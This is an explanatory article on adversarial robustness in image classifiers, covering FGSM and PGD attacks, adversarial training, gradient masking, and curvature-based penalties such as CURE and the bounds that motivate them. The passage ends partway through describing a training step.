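# Curvature and local-linearity penalties as tests of whether flat geometry makes neural networks robust

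## What question do these training methods test?

Curvature and local-linearity penalties are methods for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that the network's error changes smoothly and predictably as the image changes. Researchers introduced the two best-known ones in 2018 and 2019. Networks trained to withstand deliberately altered images have unusually flat error surfaces around each image, and the penalties were a way to test whether this flatness is what protects them.

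Adversarial examples are inputs changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a classifier gets them wrong. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They shifted each pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture still looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (both confidence figures appear in the image's caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists).

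The perturbation radius, written ε, is the limit on the change. A radius of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is the usual radius for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A radius of 4/255 is common for ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

### Slope, curvature and the distance to a mistake

An image classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities and picks the most probable class. The loss measures how wrong the result is. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it is near zero when the classifier is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong.

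Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. With the weights fixed, the loss still varies from image to image. Every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the loss is a height above that point. The decision boundary is the surface in this space where the predicted class switches. With two classes, it lies where the loss equals log 2, because the network gives the correct class a probability of one half there.

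Two derivatives describe the terrain near an image $x$. The input gradient $\nabla \ell(x)$ gives the slope: how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature: how fast the gradient itself changes as the image moves. For a small change $r$,

$$\ell(x+r) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla \ell(x)^{\top} r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r .$$

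If $H$ is zero, the loss is locally linear, so its value and gradient at $x$ exactly predict the loss nearby. "Flat" in this literature usually means close to locally linear. A flat loss in this sense can still have a steep slope, just as a steep, straight ramp has no curvature.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this approximation to bound how far an image lies from its nearest misclassified neighbour. One dimension is enough to see the idea. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 before the classifier errs, and the slope at the image is 1. With no curvature, the mistake lies at distance 1. With curvature $\nu$, it lies where $r + \nu r^2/2 = 1$, which gives

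$$r = \frac{\sqrt{1+2\nu}-1}{\nu}.$$

Low curvature helps when the slope and the required rise stay the same, a condition that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attach to their own bounds. At the original slope, curvature 4 brings the mistake in to distance 0.5, and curvature 12 brings it in to about 0.33. But a slope of 2 with no curvature also puts the mistake at 0.5, and a slope of 0.5 with curvature 1 puts it at 1, the same distance as for the original straight line.

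The condition also largely explains an old disagreement. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large when $n$ is in the thousands, even if $\epsilon$ is tiny. This argument is correct for steep linear functions, but in a shallow one $mn$ is small, so the same change in the inputs shifts the output only slightly.

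### How attacks and adversarial training work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes one step. Compute the input gradient, keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by ε in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla \ell(x)).$$

If the loss is linear within the allowed radius, no allowed change increases it more than moving each pixel value as far as possible in the direction that raises the loss. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) states this condition as a gradient that stays constant throughout the allowed region. Where the loss curves, the gradient at the starting image can poorly predict the loss at the edge of the region.

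Projected gradient descent (PGD) accounts for curvature in the loss by taking smaller steps. It starts at a random point within the radius, takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, clips any pixel value outside the limit, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

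$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ is the weights and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates the solution. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, updated the weights on the perturbed images, then attacked again because the network had changed. Each attack step requires another backward pass through the network. This extra computation is a practical reason to want a faster substitute, apart from any interest in causes.

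### Why a robustness figure needs an attack and a radius

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack at a specified radius. The number means very little without both. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unperturbed images. At radius 8, the same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The radius matters just as much. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested one classifier and found that it kept 48.0% accuracy at 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255.

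All such figures are upper limits. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead or stall attacks although adversarial examples still exist. Their purpose-built attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

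A jagged loss surface can mask gradients. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) describes networks whose loss surface is so convoluted that a gradient attack cannot find a harmful change to the input within a few steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded an extreme case, a network with 86.7% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

A loss with almost no slope can also hide adversarial examples from an attack, which is a more awkward problem for methods that try to flatten the loss. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant changes none of its decisions, so every adversarial example remains. But the probability of the predicted class rises to nearly 1, and the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero until the computer rounds it to exactly zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10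 network in roughly this state. Its accuracy under their version of PGD was 79.7% with the cross-entropy loss and 41.2% with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. Another network's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 0.0% with the same change of loss.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. One-step attacks may beat multi-step ones, or attacks that see only the network's outputs may beat attacks with full access. Random guessing may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and an attack with no limit on how much it changes the input may fail.

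Croce and Hein addressed this problem with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one for each of the losses just described. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 published models without random components, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. It lowered the figure for Mądry and colleagues' network to 44.0%. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a final one. It is still widely used, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and uses it to evaluate its models.

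### Cause, by-product or common effect

Adversarially trained networks have much flatter loss surfaces than ordinary ones, and at least three explanations fit this. The flatness may cause the robustness, as the one-dimensional calculation suggests it could. It may be a by-product of training on attacked images and offer no protection. Or another change, such as a shallower slope or a decision boundary further from the images, may produce both the flatness and the robustness.

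Measuring more adversarially trained networks will not settle this, since all three accounts predict the same correlation. Testing them requires changing the flatness and measuring the effect on robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this in what they called a "synthesis" approach. They took ordinary trained networks, trained them for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) with an added penalty on loss curvature, and then attacked them with PGD. The training never minimised the loss on an attacked image. It was still not entirely separate from adversarial training, because the penalty compares the gradient at each image with the gradient a short step away in the FGSM direction.

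To read the outcome one needs an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one for comparison, with the same architecture, attack and radius. The share of robustness recovered is then

$$\frac{A_{\text{penalty}} - A_{\text{ordinary}}}{A_{\text{adversarial}} - A_{\text{ordinary}}},$$

where each $A$ is a robust accuracy.

Full recovery would show that imposing flatness with that penalty is enough to produce the robustness. It would not show that robust networks have to be flat, or that adversarial training works through flatness. Adversarial training could produce the same robustness in a different way, so testing its mechanism would also call for the reverse experiment, which is to train on attacked images while somehow keeping the loss curved.

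If networks trained with these penalties did not recover robustness, that would be strong evidence against the claim that flatness alone is enough to make a network robust, provided that someone had checked that the curvature fell. If the curvature stayed high, the experiment would not have tested that claim.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got a partial recovery, which is hard to interpret. Flatness might be one cause among several, or it might be the whole cause and the penalty imposed it only in part, along too few directions or over too short a distance. They suggest that the shortfall may come from higher-order effects that a curvature penalty misses, or from poorly chosen settings. They still concluded that flatness was "a driving effect" and not a by-product. A large recovery supports that conclusion only if the penalty changed little besides flatness.

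A penalty can't change a network's curvature alone, because it acts through the weights, which also set the slope, the confidence and the position of the decision boundary. If robustness rises after the penalty has lowered both curvature and slope, the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible. Some penalties target both by design. The one that Qin and colleagues proposed has one term for departures from linearity and another for the size of the gradient. Such a combination may make an excellent defence, but it can't isolate the effect of flatness.

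### Three things called flatness

The word "flat" is also ambiguous because it can describe several quantities. Loss curvature is how fast the input gradient changes as the image changes. Boundary curvature is how much the surface separating two predicted classes bends. Weight-space flatness is how little the loss changes when the network's weights are perturbed but the image stays the same. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) studies weight-space flatness for the loss on adversarial examples.

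Even a very simple model can be flat in one of these senses and curved in another. Logistic regression, for example, has a perfectly flat boundary and a curved loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which concerns the stability of explanations of a network's output, connects curvature in the inputs with curvature in the weights. Even with such a link, evidence about one kind of curvature does not automatically apply to another.

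A penalty can also fail to track the property it is meant to control. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows this for a proxy for weight-space flatness that other researchers had used as a training penalty. Adding the same vector to every class's row of weights in the last layer shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities do not change and the network computes the same function. The exact flatness measure also stays the same, but the proxy changes because it contains the overall size of those weights, and a large enough shift can make it arbitrarily large. When Opazo trained such equivalent networks for one step with the penalty, their predictions changed in different ways.

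A penalty on input curvature avoids this problem, because two networks that compute the same probabilities have the same loss at every image and therefore the same input Hessian. The rescaling problem remains. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves every decision and every adversarial example unchanged but alters the slope and curvature of the loss. Whether they rise or fall depends on how confident the network was to begin with. At an image that the network classifies correctly, a very large constant drives both towards zero, as in the masking case above. A constant very close to zero does the same, by leaving the network almost undecided between the classes. Between those extremes, shrinking the logits of an overconfident network can make the loss steeper, and Croce and Hein recovered usable gradients from one such network by dividing its logits. Lower curvature after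 training may therefore partly reflect a change in the network's confidence that leaves adversarial examples no further away.

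## Why was low curvature thought to make networks robust?

The belief began when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared networks before and after a short extra round of training on attacked images, which they call adversarial fine-tuning. They started with a normally trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They chose fine-tuning over adversarial training from scratch because it changes fewer other things. They made the attacked images with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. Then they measured how the loss around test images had changed.

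### What adversarial training does to the loss surface

An image in either collection has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the Hessian has 3,072 eigenvalues, each giving the curvature along one of 3,072 perpendicular directions. To estimate them without building the full matrix, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the gradients at two nearby points. For a direction $z$ and a small step $h$,

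$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}.$$

The step must not be too small. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs is made up of linear pieces, so its logits have no curvature inside each piece and bend only at the boundaries between pieces. An infinitesimal step would miss these boundaries, but a longer one crosses them, as an attack does.

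They averaged the eigenvalues, which measure the curvature of the loss, over 100 random test images. In the ordinary networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero, so the loss curved sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Fine-tuning drastically reduced the large eigenvalues on both datasets. Slices through the decision boundary also looked flatter after fine-tuning, but this was judged by eye and concerns the curvature of the boundary rather than the loss.

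Robustness rose at the same time. At radius 4/255, fine-tuning raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 38.0% to 61.0% under FGSM, from 11.0% to 57.5% under DeepFool, from 0.5% to 57.2% under seven-step PGD, and from 0.2% to 56.9% under twenty-step PGD.

The gap between the weakest and the strongest attack is itself a rough gauge of curvature. Extra steps help an attacker only if the gradient changes along the way. Between FGSM and twenty-step PGD the gap was 37.8 percentage points before fine-tuning and 4.1 after it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical: the robust network is "easier to fool" in the sense that a crude attack works almost as well as an elaborate one. (A small gap is not proof of flatness, because masked gradients can stall both attacks equally.)

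They also compared the direction of the gradient with the direction of greatest curvature. The cosine of the angle between them, averaged over 1,000 test images, was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after. For two random directions in 3,072 dimensions, it would be about 0.02. The cosine may have risen because fine-tuning removed much of the logits' own curvature and left mostly the curvature that comes from the cross-entropy formula. With two classes and perfectly linear logits, the loss curves only along its gradient, so the cosine is exactly 1.

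Qin and colleagues approached the same question by varying the attack used in training. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of PGD per update. Throughout training they tracked the largest error that the linear prediction makes anywhere within the radius:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla \ell(x) \right|.$$

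Finding the worst $\delta$ took a separate search of 50 gradient steps. $\gamma$ was around 10 with one or two training steps and around 0.1 with four or more. A ten-class network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of log 10, about 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the linear prediction useless, while an error of 0.1 is minor. $\gamma$ later became the core of their penalty, LLR.

Robust accuracy changed at the same point. Qin and colleagues tested the networks with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. The networks trained with 1 and 2 steps scored 0.0%, while those trained with 4, 8 and 16 steps scored 45.9%, 46.0% and 46.1%. All five networks had between 83% and 88% accuracy on unperturbed images.

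This is better evidence than a comparison of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, because all five networks trained on attacked images. Exposure to such images alone evidently produces neither flatness nor robustness. But the number of steps also sets the strength of the training attack, and a stronger attack could produce flatness and robustness separately. Another problem is that the one- and two-step networks had loss surfaces convoluted enough to defeat the weak attack they trained against, a form of the sudden failure seen in one-step training. The experiment therefore compares working adversarial training with broken adversarial training. It provides little evidence about degrees of flatness among networks that work, because going from 4 steps to 16 gained only 0.2 points.

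Low curvature and robustness have been found together in quite different networks and with different measures. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. They then measured how far its last hidden layer departed from a linear prediction as they moved away from test images. With adversarial training, the prediction stayed accurate out to about the perturbation radius used in training, even in the direction of an attack. The errors were much larger without it.

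*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every linear piece of a ReLU network along a straight line between two images. Networks trained for robustness, either with PGD or with DiffAI, which aims for provable robustness, had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance than networks trained normally.

The pattern also appears in ImageNet classifiers. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) tested the Swin Transformer, a large modern image classifier. For pairs of random points within 4/255 of an image, the paper compared the loss at a weighted average of the two points with the same weighted average of their losses. The two values are equal if the loss is linear. The average squared difference was 0.00355 for the normally trained network and 0.0000082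 for the adversarially trained one.

### How curvature brings mistakes closer

None of these measurements explains why flatness should protect anything. For that, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked out the full version of the one-dimensional calculation given earlier, for two classes, any number of pixel values and a loss that is exactly quadratic near the image. The classifier errs once the loss reaches a threshold $t$, which is log 2 for the usual loss. Four quantities then matter:

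- the loss margin $c = t - \ell(x)$, which is how far the loss must rise before the classifier errs;
- the gradient $g = \nabla \ell(x)$;
- the largest eigenvalue $\nu$ of the Hessian, which they take to be zero or positive, and its direction $u$, a vector of length 1;
- the shortest change $r^*$ that raises the loss by $c$, with length measured in the ordinary Euclidean way.

To get a lower bound on the length of $r^*$, consider any change $r$ of length $\alpha$. Its linear effect on the loss is $g^\top r$, which is largest when $r$ points along the gradient and so cannot exceed $\|g\|\alpha$. Its quadratic effect is $\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, which cannot exceed $\tfrac12 \nu\alpha^2$ because no direction curves upwards more than $u$. A change that fools the classifier must therefore satisfy

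$$\|g\|\,\alpha + \tfrac12 \nu \alpha^2 \ge c.$$

Solving this for $\alpha$ gives the smallest length at which fooling the classifier is possible at all.

The upper bound comes from trying one particular direction. Move along $u$, choosing whichever way the loss slopes upwards. The loss then rises by exactly $|g^\top u|\alpha + \tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$. The length at which this reaches $c$ is enough to fool the classifier, so the shortest fooling change cannot be longer. Both bounds solve the same equation, $q\alpha + \tfrac12\nu\alpha^2 = c$, with a different slope $q$. Its solution is

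$$D(q) = \frac{\sqrt{q^2 + 2\nu c} - q}{\nu},$$

and the shortest fooling change therefore satisfies

$$D(\|g\|) \;\le\; \|r^*\| \;\le\; D(|g^\top u|).$$

Both bounds shrink as $\nu$ grows, which is the theoretical argument for low curvature. At $\nu = 0$ the lower bound becomes $c/\|g\|$, the distance at which a linear function reaches the threshold.

Some numbers make the roles of slope and curvature clearer. With a loss margin of 1, the lower bound is:

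| Gradient norm | ν = 0 | ν = 1 | ν = 10 | ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.073 |

At a gradient norm of 1, raising the curvature from 0 to 10 cuts the guaranteed distance by almost two thirds, from 1 to 0.36. At a gradient norm of 10, the same increase makes almost no difference, because the gradient alone limits the distance to 0.1. At a gradient norm of 0.1, raising the curvature from 0 to just 1 cuts the distance from 10 to 1.3. A loss with no curvature and a gradient norm of 10 therefore has a shorter guaranteed distance than one with a curvature of 10 and a gradient norm of 1.

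Rewriting the lower bound shows where this pattern comes from:

$$\frac{c}{\|g\|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1+2k}-1}{k}, \qquad k = \frac{\nu c}{\|g\|^2}.$$

The first factor is the straight-slope distance. The second is the fraction of that distance that remains after accounting for curvature, and it depends only on $k$. This fraction is 100% at $k=0$, 73% at $k=1$ and 36% at $k=10$. The effect of curvature depends on its size relative to the square of the slope, so no value of $\nu$ is high or low by itself.

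A small gradient isn't enough for robustness either. As the gradient shrinks to zero, the lower bound approaches $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$. With a margin $c$ of 1 and curvature $\nu$ of 10, that is 0.45, so a misclassified image can lie that close to an image where the loss has no slope.

The two bounds coincide if the gradient lies along $u$, so the measured cosines show how tight they are. When the gradient norm, curvature and margin are all 1, the shortest fooling change is between 0.73 and 1.05 at the cosine measured before fine-tuning, and between 0.73 and 0.78 at the cosine measured after. For the fine-tuned network, the formula therefore nearly gives the actual distance under the quadratic model.

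### How a perfectly linear model can be fooled

An older theory concerns networks with zero curvature, the first column of the table. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on linearity, disputing the speculation that deep networks are too nonlinear. Designers choose ReLUs and similar components because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the same linearity makes these networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. In 2016, Tanay and Griffin described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

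The argument is that many small effects add up. Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-sized images computes a score $s = w^\top x + b$ from 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and predicts class A if the score is positive. Each weight is +0.05 or −0.05, and one image has a score of 4.6, which the logistic function converts to 99% confidence in class A.

An attacker can lower every pixel value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raise every one that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.0016, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by 4.8, to −0.2, and the classifier picks class B. This happens even though the score is a linear function of the image, with zero curvature everywhere.

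Random changes of the same size barely affect the score, because their effects mostly cancel. If each pixel value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.09. This is why a classifier can work well on very noisy images and still fail under an attack that changes each pixel value no more than the noise does. Training on noisy images is therefore a poor substitute for training on attacked ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with every pixel randomly shifted up or down by the full radius, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network of the same kind trained without the noise.

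A linear classifier's vulnerability depends on its score relative to its weights. The smallest uniform change that brings an image to the boundary is $|s| / \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example that is 4.6 / 153.6 = 0.030, or 7.6/255. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for a change twice as large, which moves the image across the boundary to the same distance on the other side. A linear classifier that gave the image the same score of 4.6 with weights of 0.005 would also have zero curvature, but the 8/255 attack would lower its score by only 0.48 and it would still be right.

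Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a real linear classifier, a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% after an FGSM change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. That change is far larger than 8/255, but people can still read the digits because they are nearly black and white. A linear score has no curvature, and FGSM finds the most damaging change to it exactly, so curvature can't explain the failure.

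*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves a result that extends the point to networks with several layers and random weights. The proof starts from a fact about linear functions in $d$ dimensions. If $w$ points in a random direction, $w^\top x$ is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its maximum for vectors of those lengths, so changing $x$ by about that fraction of its length is enough to flip the sign of the output. In 3,072 dimensions, the fraction is 1.8%.

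Bartlett and colleagues then proved that random ReLU networks behave similarly if the number of layers is fixed and every layer is wide enough. With high probability, the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around a given input, and its size stays above a constant. A small step along the gradient, again of the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ relative to the input, therefore flips the sign of the output. The adversarial example exists here because the network is nearly linear. When they let the number of layers grow with the input dimension, they found random networks that compute an almost constant function, with almost no slope for an attack to use.

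*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient-based procedure also finds adversarial examples in random networks with other activation functions. It points out that general geometric arguments can show that most inputs in a high-dimensional space lie close to a decision boundary, but do not explain why a method as simple as FGSM can cross it. Near-linearity explains this, because the gradient at the starting point remains a useful direction to follow.

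These theorems concern untrained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour.

### How both explanations can be right

Sotoudeh and Thakur partly answered this for trained networks by tracing the straight line from a test image to its misclassified FGSM version. The line crossed many of the network's linear pieces, so the network was not linear over that distance. In ordinary networks, the line usually crossed more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction.

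A network made of many linear pieces can still be nearly linear, because neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line. The difference averaged more than 250%, and they concluded that this falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

Ordinary trained networks are not close to linear over the distance an attack covers, so linearity cannot fully explain why they fail. The arithmetic of the 3,072 small changes still holds, because it shows only that linearity is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. A gradient can also describe the loss poorly and still be good enough for an attacker. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ordinary network, a single FGSM step at 4/255 cut accuracy from roughly 95% to 38.0%. Nearly all the images still classified correctly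 after that step were misclassified under an attack that recomputed the gradient as it went. Ordinary networks seem to suffer from both steepness and curvature.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented their finding as a contradiction of the older view, writing that linearity of the loss is "on the contrary, beneficial for robustness". The two views are compatible in the table of lower bounds, because their finding concerns differences along a row and the linear explanation concerns differences down the first column. A network can improve in either way, or in both.

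The two views also concern different distances. An ordinary network can be too linear over the distance between classes and not linear enough for pixel changes of a few 255ths. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with a hidden layer, unlike a linear model, can be nearly constant around each training image and still give different images different outputs. This requires curvature, because the output must change slowly near the images and quickly somewhere between the classes. Roth and colleagues similarly describe the ideal robust classifier as almost constant within each class region, with sharp transitions between regions. Their measurements partly fit this description. Adversarial training enlarged the linear pieces around test images but not around random points far from any real image.

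Goodfellow and colleagues looked for robustness in more strongly nonlinear models, including a radial basis function network, which is confident only near centres it has learned. The network misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, compared with 99.9% for a shallow linear-type classifier, and its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%. But it generalised poorly, and the deeper versions they tried that resisted attacks had high error even on their training images. Adversarial training of ordinary architectures proved more practical, and it made the loss near images more linear.

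### What the bound takes for granted

The bound applies to the Euclidean length of a change, while most attacks limit the change to each pixel value. The bound can be converted to a per-pixel limit, but the resulting guarantee is much weaker. A change of at most $\epsilon$ to each of 3,072 pixel values can have a Euclidean length of up to $55.4\,\epsilon$, so a guarantee that covers Euclidean distances up to 1 covers per-pixel changes only up to 0.018, or 4.6/255.

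The quadratic model is a more serious limitation, as the linear classifier from the previous example shows. The classifier's score has no curvature, but its cross-entropy loss does, because of the logarithm. At the image with 99% confidence, the gradient norm of the loss is 0.028, the largest eigenvalue is 0.076 and the margin is 0.68. Extending the slope in a straight line puts the nearest mistake at a Euclidean distance of about 25, and the quadratic formula puts it at 3.9. The true distance is 1.7. The gradient and the direction of greatest curvature coincide in this example, so the upper and lower bounds are equal, and both are more than twice the true distance.

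The error arises because the loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident. Its slope and curvature are tiny there and grow as the score falls, but a quadratic has fixed curvature and cannot represent this change. The formula bounds the distance in the quadratic model, and certifying a real network would require bounding the loss over the whole region.

Measurements on ImageNet suggest that adversarial training does not remove this problem. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the loss from clean images towards attacked versions of them, and found that the gradient norm increased considerably along the way, even in the adversarially trained network. The slope and curvature at the clean image therefore underestimate how steep the loss becomes towards the attacked one.

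The condition that slope and margin stay fixed is the hardest to reconcile with the measurements that prompted the theory. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured slope and curvature for the same Swin Transformer after normal and adversarial training. The slope, measured by the average gradient norm, fell from 28.7 to 0.31, and the curvature, measured by the average largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, fell from about a million to 0.75. The margin also changed for at least some images, since accuracy on unperturbed images dropped from 84.2% to 77.2% and a misclassified image has no margin.

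Part of the fall in curvature follows from the fall in slope. If a loss shrinks by a factor of ten, so do its gradient and Hessian, although its shape is the same. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, proposed dividing the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient to remove this effect. They call this ratio normalised curvature. Adversarial training reduced it from about 10,000 to 2.2 in the Swin Transformer, so the training made the loss much straighter relative to its slope instead of only scaling it down.

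Slope is still a strong rival explanation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also summed the absolute values of the gradient's entries at each image for a published, adversarially trained Swin Transformer. This sum times ε is the linear estimate of how much FGSM raises the loss. The sum averaged 11 at images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 where it succeeded.

Putting the Swin averages into the lower bound, with a margin of 1, gives a rough idea of how lowering the slope and lowering the curvature might combine. With the normally trained network's slope and curvature, the guaranteed distance is 0.0014. Lowering only the slope to its adversarially trained value leaves the distance at 0.0014, because the curvature dominates the bound. Lowering only the curvature raises it to 0.035, and lowering both raises it to 1.3. These figures are only illustrative, because the spread in the measurements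 is larger than the averages themselves and no real loss is quadratic with a curvature of a million over any useful distance. Within the model, though, most of the gain requires reducing both the curvature and the slope.

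## What happens when curvature is penalised directly?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a penalty called CURE (curvature regularisation) to test whether low curvature produces robustness. They reported that CURE recovered between 83% and 90% of the robustness that adversarial training gives.

### From eigenvalues to a usable penalty

CURE starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ of the input Hessian. Squaring makes downward curvature count as much as upward curvature. It also lets large eigenvalues dominate the sum. One eigenvalue of 4 contributes 16, while 3,000 eigenvalues of 0.01 together contribute 0.3.

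Nobody could compute 3,072 eigenvalues for every image at every training step, but the sum of squares doesn't require them. It equals the trace of $H^2$ (the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries). If $z$ is a random vector whose entries are independent and standard normal, the average of $zz^\top$ is the identity matrix, and so

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \operatorname{tr}(H^2) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(H^2\,\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]\right) = \mathbb{E}\left[z^\top H^2 z\right] = \mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|^2 .$$

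It is therefore enough to multiply $H$ by random vectors and average the squared lengths of the results. The product $Hz$ comes from comparing gradients at two points, as in the curvature measurements described earlier, which gives

$$L = \frac{1}{h^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\big\|^2 .$$

This version still takes a lot of computation, because each random vector requires a backward pass and most random vectors largely miss the few directions in which the loss curves. Suppose one direction holds nearly all the curvature. A random unit vector captures, on average, 1/3,072 of the squared eigenvalue. A unit vector along the gradient captures a fraction equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the gradient and the curved direction. That cosine averaged 0.43 in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so the gradient captures at least 0.18 of the squared eigenvalue on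 average, more than 500 times as much as a random vector.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore replaced the average over random vectors with a single direction per image, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1:

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))}{\|\operatorname{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))\|}.$$

They preferred the gradient's sign because they planned to test against attacks with a per-pixel limit, and they got almost identical results with the gradient itself. Later measurements support the choice. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, compares the gradient at an image with the gradient after a random step and after an adversarial step. The gradient often changes less after the random step, as expected if the loss curves most in the directions that attacks take.

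The final penalty is

$$L_r = \big\|\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\big\|^2 ,$$

and training minimises $\ell(x) + \gamma L_r$, where the weight $\gamma$ has absorbed the constant $1/h^2$. The penalty is zero whenever the gradient is the same at both points, however steep the loss is.

### One training step and its cost

For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. Compute the input gradient at each image.
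2. Move a distance $h$ from the image along the sign of that gradient.
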